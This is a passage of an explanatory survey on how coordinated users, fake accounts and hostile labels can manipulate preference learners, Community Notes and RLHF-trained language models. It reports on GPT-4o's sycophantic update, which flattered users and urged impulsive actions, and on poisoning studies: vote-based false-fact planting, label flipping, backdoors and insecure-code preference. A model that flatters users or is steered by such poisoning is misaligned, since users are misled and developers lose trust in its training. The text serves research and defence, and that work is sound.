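Hospitals have licences that an authority can check, but most users of a chatbot or video site have nothing comparable. Tournesol, a platform that learns shared preferences, asks people to compare YouTube videos and turns their comparisons into a common score for each video, to decide which ones to recommend more widely. It uses a softer identity check than a licence. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method Tournesol has used since September 2023.

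Trust starts with e-mail addresses. An address at the World Health Organization counts as evidence of a distinct person, whereas one from a provider that lets anybody open many accounts does not. Trusted users can then vouch for others. If $P_v$ is 1 for a user with a recognised address and 0 for anyone else, user $v$'s trust satisfies

$$T_v = \min\left\{P_v + 0.8\sum_{u}\frac{T_u}{5+n_u},\; 1\right\},$$

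where the sum covers everyone who vouches for $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of people that user $u$ vouches for.

A fully trusted person who vouches for one friend gives them 0.13 units of trust. If that person vouches for 20 fake accounts, each gets 0.032 units, for a total of 0.64. The fake accounts can vouch for further fakes, but each step passes on at most 80% of the trust. Hoang and colleagues prove that one person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust, no matter how many accounts they create. The limit fails if whoever manages a trusted e-mail domain is careless, because they could hand out any number of fully trusted addresses.

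Tournesol also gives untrusted users some influence, but limits their combined weight. For each video, the extra voting weight given to users beyond their trust can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of those who rated it. If 50 fully trusted people rate a video publicly, the limit is 7. Ten untrusted users would then get a weight of 0.7 each, and a thousand would get 0.007 each. In this case, fake accounts can't gain more than about 12% of the total weight, however many there are.

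The limit protects the score better than it protects honest newcomers who have no recognised address and nobody to vouch for them. If ten of these newcomers rate the video, their combined weight is 7. If an attacker then adds 990 fake accounts, the newcomers' combined weight falls to 0.07. An attacker who can't move the score very far can still remove almost all of the newcomers' influence on it.

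Tournesol also gives private ratings half the weight of public ones, because outsiders can't check them for signs of fraud. Privacy may matter to someone recommending a video that criticises their government or employer.

Proof of personhood, a stricter approach, tries to establish that each account belongs to a different person without necessarily revealing who that person is. Some schemes scan people's irises, and others rely on government documents. Others require people to attend one of many events held at the same time in different places, because nobody can be at two of them. With suitable cryptography, a person can show a service that they hold a valid credential without showing which one, and can use a different pseudonym for each service so that their accounts can't be linked.

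Every kind of identity check excludes some people, because not everyone has government papers, can travel to an event or is willing to have their eyes scanned. Cryptography can hide a person's identity from the chatbot company, but whoever issued the credential still had to examine the person or their documents. If biometric data leak, people can't change their irises the way they can change a password. Huang and colleagues note that even a simple login can change what a system learns, because people may behave differently when they are not anonymous.

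Even a perfect check for duplicate accounts would show only that each account belongs to a different person. It wouldn't show whether that person is a principal or whether their feedback is honest. An attacker could pay people to vote or to hand over their credentials, and would then control a bloc of real people instead of a set of duplicates.

### Copies of answers

Someone with only one account can also manipulate some systems by adding near-copies of the answers being compared. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-identical answers can change the scores that standard RLHF learns, even if every label is honest.

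The cause is the Borda score from earlier, which averages how often an answer beats each of the others. Suppose 35% of labelers rank three answers A-B-C, 25% rank them A-C-B, and 40% rank them B-C-A. Answer A beats each rival 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C 75% of the time, an average of 57.5%, so A comes first. Now someone adds an answer that differs from C by a single synonym. A's average is still 60%, but B now beats two of its three rivals 75% of the time, and its average rises to 63.3%. B now comes first, although 60% of labelers still like A best and no one's preferences have changed.

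Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others when fitting the reward model. They prove that adding a near-copy of an answer then has little effect on the scores. In a small test on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human labelers, near-copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

Copied answers are easier to deal with than copied accounts. A developer can compare the text of two answers to measure how similar they are, and reducing the weight of a redundant answer doesn't take away anyone's vote. But the weighted fit doesn't protect against duplicate accounts, because extra accounts change how often labelers appear to prefer one answer to another, and the fit takes those proportions as given.

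## What can a coordinated bloc do that its members cannot do alone?

Even with a perfect identity check, real people can manipulate a system by coordinating their feedback. A rule is group-strategyproof if no set of people can misreport together so that all of them gain. This is a stronger requirement than strategyproofness, which covers only people acting alone, and many strategyproof rules don't meet it.

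A bloc cannot move the median on a single scale without leaving at least one of its members worse off. To raise the shared room's median of 3, someone in the bloc who wants 3 or less must report a number above 3, and that person then gets a result they like less. To lower it, someone who wants 3 or more must report a number below 3, and they also end up with a result they like less.

### Trading votes

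When a system decides two questions, people can trade votes. Suppose A and B disagree on two questions that a chatbot often gets. A values getting their way at 3 on the first question and 1 on the second, while B values it at 1 on the first and 3 on the second. The system answers in proportion to the votes, one of the rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues proved strategyproof.

If both vote honestly, their votes cancel out and each gets their way half the time, which is worth $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$ to each of them. If they instead both vote A's way on the first question and B's way on the second, each always wins the question they care about more, which is worth 3.

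| | B keeps the deal | B votes honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1.5, B gets 3.5 |
| **A votes honestly** | A gets 3.5, B gets 1.5 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 0.5 more by voting honestly, and the same goes for B. This follows from strategyproofness, which makes an honest vote the best response to anything the others do, even if they keep their promises. A strategyproof rule can't prevent such deals, but it gives every partner a reason to break them, so the bloc needs trust, repeated dealings or a way to check how its members voted. Secret feedback makes checking harder. Tournesol makes it easier by giving extra weight to public ratings, which a bloc can inspect as easily as someone looking for fraud can.

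The deal in the table benefits both A and B and raises total welfare from 4 to 6. It lets them express how much they care, which a vote count doesn't measure. But suppose a third person, C, sides with B on the first question and with A on the second, and values each at 3. Under honest voting, C gets their way two-thirds of the time, for a total of 4. The deal reduces this to one-third of the time, for a total of 2. A and B each gain only 0.67, so the three are worse off overall.

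The coordinate-wise median has the same weakness. Suppose one person badly wants the shared room brighter, another badly wants it warmer, and a third wants neither. If all three answer honestly, the medians leave the room dim and cool. If the first two both ask for a bright, warm room, they get it.

### Planting a signal

People who want the same thing have no deal to break, and they can gain by all adopting the same unusual behaviour, which a learner then picks up as a pattern. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action, and much of their work builds on a framework that Hardt and colleagues published in 2023. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who all insert the same formatting tag in their résumés. They hope that software sorting applicants by skill will learn to associate the tag with a skill in demand.

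If the bloc supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data, the software learns from the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^{*} + (1-\alpha)P_0,$$

where $P_0$ is the ordinary data and $P^{*}$ is the bloc's edited data. The bloc's success is the probability that the trained classifier gives the wanted label to a résumé with the tag. The smallest share that achieves a chosen level of success is the critical mass.

A small bloc can succeed because a good classifier gives each kind of résumé the label that is most common among résumés like it, and hardly anyone else uses the tag. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, prove a lower bound on success. For a single bloc and a classifier that fits its data perfectly, it reduces to

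$$S \ge 1 - \xi\,\Delta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary résumés that already have the tag. $\Delta$ is how far the wanted label trails the most common one among them, and is at most 1. With $\Delta = 1$, the guaranteed success rates are:

| Ordinary résumés with the tag | Bloc supplies 0.1% of the data | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
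| 1 in 100 | no guarantee | 1% | 91% |

A bloc with a rare tag can do as well as one a hundred times larger with a common tag, so the choice of strategy matters as much as the number of members. The figures in the table apply when members control both their résumés and the labels attached to them. If they can change only the résumés, and every résumé has at least a 10% chance of getting the label the bloc wants anyway, the guarantee for a 1% bloc with the rare tag falls from 99% to about 92%.

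In recommender systems, a bloc usually targets an item rather than a label. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes ways for users of music services to coordinate so that the services recommend emerging artists more fairly. The users can't modify the model, so they steer it through their own behaviour.

### When several blocs act at once

Blocs can unintentionally interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict candidates' jobs from résumés while two blocs each planted their own signal. In some cases, a bloc that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when the other acted too. In a second set of experiments, blocs tried to promote or bury films in a recommender system by giving them the highest or lowest possible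 rating. A bloc's size mattered more there than how similar its members' tastes were.

The full bound that Battiloro and colleagues prove includes a penalty for this kind of competition. For a perfect classifier, it is

$$\text{overlap} \times \frac{\text{share of the data from blocs that want a different label}}{\text{share from this bloc}},$$

where the overlap is the largest share of one bloc's edited data that looks like another's signal. If two blocs each supply 1% of the data, want different labels and have an overlap of 5%, the guarantee in the earlier example falls from 99% to 94%. A rival three times as large would reduce it to about 84%. A bloc that wants the same label adds nothing to the penalty, even if it uses the same tag.

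The 2025 bound assumes unlimited data and full knowledge of the other blocs' actions. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds that allow for finite samples, and each bloc can calculate a weaker version of its own guarantee while knowing little about the others. At each version of the signal, the bloc's data compete with everyone else's, and a small bloc also has to overcome sampling error. The bounds held in experiments with classifiers trained on synthetic data and US census data.

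Both papers assume that a bloc's members were a random sample of the population before they changed anything. This is doubtful for the fans of one artist, who probably had similar habits to begin with. The 2026 paper shows that the guarantees still hold under small departures from this assumption, with an extra error term added.

### Noise that protects privacy

A bloc can also steer a model without a tag. Most models learn by gradient descent, in which each example pulls the model's parameters in some direction and training follows the average pull. To move the model to a target it chooses, a bloc has to cancel the pull of everyone else's data and then add its own. If the bloc supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, cancelling requires its examples to pull, on average, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as strongly as everyone else's in the opposite direction. A bloc with 10% of the data has to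 pull nine times as strongly. Person 2 in the lawn example similarly had to overshoot to offset person 1.

Differentially private training makes this harder by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise to the total. Including one person's data then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny chance of failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$, that factor is about 2.7 for one person, but for ten people the limits multiply to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the formal guarantee hardly restricts a bloc.

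The cap and the noise can still weaken a bloc in practice. Solanki and colleagues trained classifiers on résumés, two sets of images and records from a bank's marketing campaign, tightening privacy from $\varepsilon = 15$ to $\varepsilon = 1$. On all four datasets, stricter privacy increased the share of the data that a bloc needed for near-perfect success. But it also made the classifiers less accurate, and they conclude that a firm couldn't stop a bloc this way without making its model uncompetitive.

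Privacy also benefits a bloc by making its members harder to identify. Solanki and colleagues show in a simple cost model that a bloc may prefer some privacy protection to none, even though that protection forces it to recruit more people.

All of these experiments used classifiers or recommender systems rather than shared preference learners. Applicants with the tag can get the label they want without affecting applicants who don't use it, whereas a shared preference learner has a single objective for everyone. Labelers in RLHF also don't usually write the answers they compare, so they can't insert a tag. They could agree to favour some rare feature whenever it appeared, and a reward model might learn this preference if few other labels bore on that feature. The argument about gradients applies more directly, since developers also train reward models by gradient descent, but it assumes that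 the bloc can supply whatever data the calculation requires at every step.

### Extreme tweets and many tweets

A group of users shifted what Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, learned from its many users. Fickinger and colleagues blame both how extreme the pranksters' tweets were and how many they sent. If a system takes a plain average, one can substitute for the other. A hundred tweets that are each 10 units from normal shift the average about as far as a thousand that are each 1 unit away, as long as both are a small part of the total.

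The proposed remedy of demonstrations with consequences discourages pretence but doesn't limit the influence of numbers. A thousand people who really enjoy offensive jokes aren't pretending, so they would still have a thousand people's influence.

Fickinger and colleagues also point out that Tay's users knew it was learning from them. A system trained on conversations from before people knew about it would have been harder to steer. Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, but it also had some reason to welcome users' wish for entertainment, because this brought engagement and data.

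### Ranking by agreement across groups

Counting votes favours whichever side can mobilise more people. Bridging-based ranking instead rewards support from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, where volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. Meta uses the same basic algorithm, and TikTok and Google have similar systems (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, *Gaming Consensus*, 2026).

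The algorithm predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term $\mu$ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is compared with others. $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually matches political orientation. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness beyond what the other terms can account for. The algorithm learns all of these values from the ratings, with a penalty on large ones. In general, a note appears on the post if $i_n$ exceeds 0.40.

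If the users' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing the best straight line through its ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's own viewpoint. The height of the line at the centre, where $f_u = 0$, determines its helpfulness. Suppose all the raters have a viewpoint of either −0.5 or +0.5. Ignoring the penalties, the height at the centre is:

| Ratings | Share who find the note helpful | Height at the centre |
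|---|---|---|
| 50 on the right say helpful, 50 on the left say not | 50% | 0.5 |
| 90 on the right say helpful, 10 on the left say not | 90% | 0.5 |
| All 100 say helpful | 100% | 1 |

Another thousand supporters on the right would not raise the second note's score. The algorithm can explain their support by their viewpoint, so it counts that support in the slope instead of the score. A one-sided bloc therefore gains little by recruiting more people who share its viewpoint.

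Selvam and colleagues prove that a "not helpful" rating can also raise a note's score in some circumstances. Suppose everybody who has rated a note is at −0.5 and finds it helpful. If someone at −1 then rates it as not helpful, the best-fitting line becomes steep and reaches a height of 2 at the centre.

### Faking agreement

A bloc can defeat bridging by taking up positions on both sides. The algorithm infers a user's viewpoint only from how they have rated other notes, so a person can acquire any viewpoint by rating accordingly. Selvam and colleagues simulated an attack in two phases. First, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes as a person with an assigned viewpoint would. Their inferred viewpoints ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4, covering much of the range of real users. In the second phase, accounts from across that range all rate the target note as helpful, and the algorithm treats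 this as agreement between people with opposing views.

To choose the right ratings in the first phase, the attacker has to predict each note's viewpoint and helpfulness. X publishes its code and ratings data after 48 hours, and a small neural network trained on this data made reasonable predictions from a note's text alone.

The researchers then estimated how many notes an attacker could push over the publication threshold with fewer than 10 extra ratings.

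| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% comes from the wider range, which exists among real users but wasn't reached by the simulated accounts. The figure is 7.0% for the range they did reach. Notes that people clearly disliked were safe in both cases. A phone number to verify each account costs about $3 a month, so ten ratings would cost around $30.

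These estimates cover only the core algorithm. X also looks for users who keep rating the same notes together, checks how scores change without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The last rule offers little protection here, because the attacker already has accounts on both sides. Publication also attracts new ratings, which may get a bad note taken down. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and the company has added another defence because of the study.

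The simulated attacker controls all the accounts, but a bloc of distinct people could divide the roles among themselves. Two opposed factions wouldn't need the first phase. If each agreed to support one of the other's notes, both notes would appear to have support from across the divide. Bridging therefore rewards the same kind of vote trade as the one between A and B.

Blocs can also keep helpful notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people on 20,000 notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they recognised as helpful, the system published only unhelpful notes.

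The collapse is sudden because of a filter that removes people whose ratings often conflict with the final verdicts. The filter works while dishonest raters are rare, but once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings no longer conflict with the verdicts often enough for the filter to remove them.

The raters in that test didn't coordinate. Raters who coordinate can censor one side's notes by agreeing to mark down only helpful notes with that leaning. Truong and colleagues found that between 5% and 20% of raters were enough to suppress the notes they targeted. The 12% figure comes from a single run for each setting in a simulated population without political polarisation, so the real threshold may differ.

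Even without manipulation, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in all of the paper's realistic scenarios. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it withheld only about 1%. Most of the loss in the realistic scenarios therefore seems to come from too few ratings, which also makes it easier for a small bloc to swing the result.

### Manipulation or legitimate pressure?

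X prohibits coordinated manipulation and may suspend the accounts involved. Much of the research on algorithmic collective action takes a more favourable view of coordination. Karan and colleagues argue that one person's data makes no difference to a large system, so people have to act together to promote their interests or hold its developers to account. Battiloro and colleagues see coordination as a complement to regulation and companies' choices. The methods are often the same as an attacker's, as Karan and colleagues acknowledge when they compare planted signals with fake reviews and data poisoning.

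The 2025 paper by Battiloro and colleagues describes a favourable case of coordination. A city uses a classifier to recommend one climate measure for each neighbourhood. Residents of a flood-prone waterfront work together to test their homes for water damage, interview one another, and add the truthful results to the city's data so that the classifier recommends rain gardens. Group-strategyproofness concerns misreporting, so it does not cover coordination that leads more people to give honest feedback. Such coordination can still distort the result if other people with an equal stake are less organised.

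Job applicants who add a meaningless tag are harder to defend, because the tag leads the classifier to a false conclusion about them. Adding it might still be a fair response to a classifier that treats them unfairly, but that defence depends on who loses when the bloc succeeds. Writers on collective action mostly consider users acting against a powerful firm. In a shared preference learner, much of the loss falls on other principals, such as C in the vote-trading example, who are no more powerful than the bloc.

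Firms may also have their own reasons to resist organised users. Solanki and colleagues warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext to weaken collective action, though they found no specific evidence that any company has done so.

### Discounting a bloc without silencing agreement

As with duplicate accounts, giving less weight to similar feedback penalises popular opinions. Bridging does this deliberately. In the table of ratings above, the 90 people who agree count for no more than the 10 on the other side. This may be reasonable for fact-checking notes, which are meant to persuade people who hold different views, but a preference learner that worked this way would give small minorities much influence over the majority.

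X's detector for correlated raters compares which notes people rate as well as how they rate them. Members of a bloc are more likely than strangers who happen to agree to keep rating the same obscure notes. But neighbours or fans with a common interest may do so too, and a careful bloc can vary which members rate each note.

Random invitations are more promising because they don't require the system to decide who belongs to a bloc. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, and a bloc of 500 all rate the same item. If 500 other people rate it too, the bloc supplies half of the ratings. If the service instead invites 2,000 users at random to rate the item, it can expect about 10 to belong to the bloc. If 30,000 users independently hold an opinion, about 30% of those invited would hold it too, so the method reduces the bloc's influence without discounting agreement.

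X added this defence after the study by Selvam and colleagues. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also calculates a second score from only the ratings it asked for, and it withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. The researchers estimate that sampling 1% of users would raise the cost of attacking one note about a hundredfold, to roughly $3,000.

The protection weakens if bloc members are more likely to respond. If all 10 invited members answer but only 5% of the other invited users do, the bloc makes up about 9% of respondents instead of 0.5%. Paying people to respond, or assigning them comparisons as in paid labeling, would reduce this advantage.

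When a bloc submits arguments rather than votes, a system can also give less weight to repeated arguments without giving less weight to the people who submit them. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated polls in which voters see a small selection of submitted arguments before deciding. When a bloc flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34%. Adjusting the weights for the number of authors raised it to only 44%, because most of the damage came from the arguments being the same rather than from how many there were. When members of the bloc co-signed one another's links to get around the adjustment, the bloc became weaker.

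## How much hostile feedback does it take to change a language model?

Fake votes on Chatbot Arena or Community Notes change a score the system publishes. To change a chatbot, false feedback has to affect answers nobody has rated, so its effect depends on how training generalises. In some experiments on small language models, about a hundred hostile votes or labels had a large effect, while in others several thousand had little effect.

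### Ordinary votes helped change ChatGPT

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The votes probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

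Users in this episode rated answers honestly, without trying to manipulate the model, and their votes still helped to change it in a way OpenAI didn't want.

Votes also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their votes, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it. These figures looked good, so OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. If a company trains a model on votes and then judges it partly by votes, it can miss a bias that the votes introduced during training.

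In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI confirms that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to train its models, and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The later account doesn't give the number of votes or their weight in training, and it doesn't describe any screening for hostile votes, so an outsider can't calculate how many votes it would take to deliberately change ChatGPT's behaviour.

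### One user with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false. The attacker chooses what to ask and how to vote on the answers, but the model writes them all.

The attack relies on a model's ability to answer the same request in different ways. The attacker makes a request that leaves the model about equally likely to give a true or a false answer, then rewards the false one. Rewarding the false answer is impossible if the model never gives it, and has little effect if the model always does. The attack succeeds only if the false answer also becomes more likely when other people ask an ordinary question.

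The researchers built training sets to imitate the records such a user would leave. The standard set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were hostile and the rest came from a public dataset. They trained the models with KTO, a method that learns from single up or down votes instead of comparisons between answers. The main results come from Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B.

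The researchers first let the attacker put false answers directly into the training data, to measure an upper bound on the attack's effect. They then limited the attacker to prompts and votes. The table shows how often the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted in each case, with 10% of the data hostile.

| Attacker's access and aim | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the data: facts about an invented animal | 97% | 93% |
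| Prompts and votes: facts about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack (5% before) | no clear effect |
| Prompts and votes: false financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | no clear effect |
| Prompts and votes: code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions offered one true and one false answer, so random guessing would pick the false one 50% of the time. The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but the model has only stopped favouring the true answer and does not reliably give the false one. Hillel and colleagues say that the model systematically prefers insecure code, which overstates a result of 53%. The 60% result for open coding tasks is more worrying, because people normally ask for code in that form.

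False facts hardly appeared in open answers. With sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them hostile, the model went back to what it had learned before. With 10,000 examples, half hostile, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does, such as writing a common kind of insecure code, than to replace what it has learned with a new claim.

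The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers reported 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but with KTO the same attack on the same kind of facts had reached 51% or 65%.

The attacks had little effect on the model's general ability. Zephyr scored 63.2% on a short test of general knowledge before training, 62.9% after the attack with direct access, and around 60% after the attack with prompts and votes. A developer who checked only general ability would probably miss what the attacks had changed.

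*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between choosing an answer and writing one. In its test of DPO, 10% of the training pairs favoured answers that were negative about AI. Both models, Pythia and Qwen, learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but on new prompts Pythia wrote answers that were negative about AI only 30% of the time, and Qwen only 7%. One possible reason is that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which it can do while remaining unlikely to write either.

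### Flipping labels

A paid labeler usually has even less freedom than the user in these experiments, because the developer chooses both the question and the two answers. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who reverses some labels, for example by bribing labelers or creating fake accounts.

The attacker tries to raise or lower the score of one answer by flipping the labels on comparisons in the dataset that involve similar answers. To make the task hard, the researchers tried to promote the lowest-scoring answer and demote the highest-scoring one.

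Flipping about 90 labels, or 0.3% of a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, succeeded every time in both directions with a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. The researchers then trained language models with poisoned reward models. The language model chose the target answer less than 1% of the time before the attack, 93% of the time after the attacker flipped 1% of the labels, and 99% after 5%.

These figures come from a single run, because the experiment was expensive. The dataset also made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere, because many comparisons involved the same few prompts and answers, so the attacker could find plenty of labels that affected the target. In simulated robot control, by contrast, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded between about 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the task. Promoting one answer is also a much narrower aim than changing how a chatbot behaves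 in general.

Wu and colleagues tried three defences on the language model:

- removing comparisons that looked statistically unusual
- removing the comparisons that fitted worst and training again, a simpler relative of the corruption-robust methods described earlier
- adding random noise of the kind that protects privacy, then correcting for it

None of the defences significantly reduced the attack's success, even with only 0.3% of labels flipped, though the privacy method had some success in the other domains. The flipped labels all support the same conclusion about similar answers, so a flexible model may fit them well, in which case a filter that looks for poorly fitting labels will miss them. The attacks also had little effect on the reward models' overall accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy check wouldn't reveal them either.

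### Getting the same effect with fewer flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) studied a broader change in behaviour in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers, then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect.

When a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of features, different sets of labels can lead to the same weights, just as different walks did in the park example. There are many such sets when comparisons greatly outnumber features. An attacker who knows the features and everyone's labels can calculate which set requires flipping the fewest labels.

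The researchers tested the method by training three language models with DPO. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the original attack flipped about 8,040 labels and made the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 108% longer on average. The new method needed about 5,640 flips, 30% fewer, and made answers 87% longer. With a smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, a similar reduction in flips cut the increase in length from 55% to 27%, so part of the reduction came from weakening the attack. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, the method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips and largely preserved the effect. It didn't reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where the models had more features than training comparisons.

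Kusaka and colleagues tested no defences, but their theory suggests that a reward model with more features is harder to attack, at least if the features stay fixed during training. The theory also assumes that the attacker can see all the labels, which an ordinary labeler can't.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed a simplified form of DPO in which a model's choices depend on a weighted sum of known features. They proved that flipping a given label shifts the gradient used to update the model's parameters by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, at any point in training. An attacker must therefore find a small set of labels whose shifts add up to the one needed for the target behaviour. No fast method is likely to solve every case, but the paper gives two algorithms that can find good sets under certain conditions.

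On real preference data, the algorithms found successful attacks that flipped 7 of 50 labels and 10 of 401. However, the researchers had chosen those labels in advance and defined the target as the result of flipping them. The experiment shows that the algorithms can find a small attack when one exists, but not that ten flips are enough to produce a behaviour an attacker would want.

Yang and colleagues did not test defences either, but they prove conditions under which no attack of a given size can work. Suppose the target requires a total pull of 10 and each flip contributes at most 1. The attacker needs at least 10 flips if all the pulls point the same way, and at least 100 if they are all at right angles to one another. A dataset whose comparisons cover many different features is therefore harder to attack than one whose comparisons repeatedly cover the same few.

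### Does the number or the share matter?

Millions of honest ratings will outweigh a few hundred hostile ones if the effect of the hostile ratings depends on their share of the data, but not if it depends on how many there are.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the total. When 200 of 2,000 votes were hostile (10%), the model chose the false financial news 80.7% of the time in multiple-choice questions. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones (about 1%), it still did so 73% of the time.

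Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported the same pattern for documents used in a model's initial training. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models process. The number of malicious documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant, so a larger dataset gave little extra protection. They found the same pattern when they poisoned later fine-tuning. Their attacks planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. The attacker supplied whole documents, which a user who only votes cannot do.

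The number of hostile votes can matter more than their share of all feedback, because most honest feedback has nothing to do with the attacker's aim. Suppose 100 hostile votes support a claim about an invented animal. If nobody else asks about that animal, those are the only votes on the question, and another 90,000 votes on recipes and homework barely affect what the model learns about it. The rare résumé tag in the previous section let a small group succeed for the same reason.

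The result is different if honest people also give feedback on the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Suppose 10,000 ordinary comparisons are between a formal and an informal answer, and people choose the formal one 70% of the time. Adding 100 hostile labels for informal answers lowers this to 69.3%. With 100,000 ordinary comparisons, the same 100 labels lower it only to 69.9%. In this case the effect depends on the proportion of labels that are hostile, so an attacker needs ten times as many labels to have the same effect on a dataset ten times as large.

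Yang and colleagues' formula leads to the same distinction. The pull an attacker needs equals the total resistance from the ordinary comparisons, and a comparison adds a little resistance only if it involves the features the attacker wants to change. They also cite a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues, which shows that an attacker who adds comparisons to a dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's size. This result and the findings of Hillel and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, if they describe different kinds of target.

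*PoisonBench* (2024) tested attacks that make a model mention a chosen name more often, and found that each extra percentage point of poisoned preference data multiplied the frequency by a roughly constant factor. This appears to suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, but the two rise together if the dataset stays the same size, so the result can't show which one matters. In a separate test of attacks that make a model's answers worse, the damage depended on the training method, and a method called IPO was the most resilient.

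The distinction also affects who can manipulate a shared preference learner. Principals who exaggerate usually care about things that affect many answers, such as length, tone or caution, so other people's feedback counteracts the exaggeration. An outsider who wants to plant a false claim can pick a subject that hardly anyone else rates. None of these experiments tested a safeguard for rarely rated subjects, such as the regularised median described earlier.

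### From small models to deployed chatbots

The language models these researchers trained were all much smaller than the ones companies now deploy. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5, but only to check that a stronger model would sometimes give the false answer when prompted, which it did in 43% of 150 attempts. They didn't train GPT-5 on votes for those answers, so the test shows that an attacker could collect false answers to vote for, but not that the votes would change the model. The results of Souly and colleagues are a reason not to rely on size for protection, though their largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

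A deployed chatbot also learns from more than users' votes. In the KTO experiments, the model trained only on the 2,000 votes. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, so a false claim that won votes might still lose reward for being wrong. This protection can fail when votes have too much weight, as it did in the sycophancy episode, but those votes came from users in general, not one person.

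A single user might also struggle to get enough votes into the training data. If a company trained on a random 1% of its votes, a user would have to cast about 10,000 votes for 100 to be used. That many votes from one account on one subject would be easy to spot, and a limit on votes per account would prevent them. The attacker would then need duplicate accounts or a bloc, with the drawbacks described in earlier sections.

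Nobody has measured how well these obstacles work against this attack. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any filters and couldn't examine commercial providers' private safeguards. The defences that failed in Wu and colleagues' experiments used only the comparisons and their labels. Providers can also see which account cast each vote, when, and what else that account has rated, but none of these experiments included that information.

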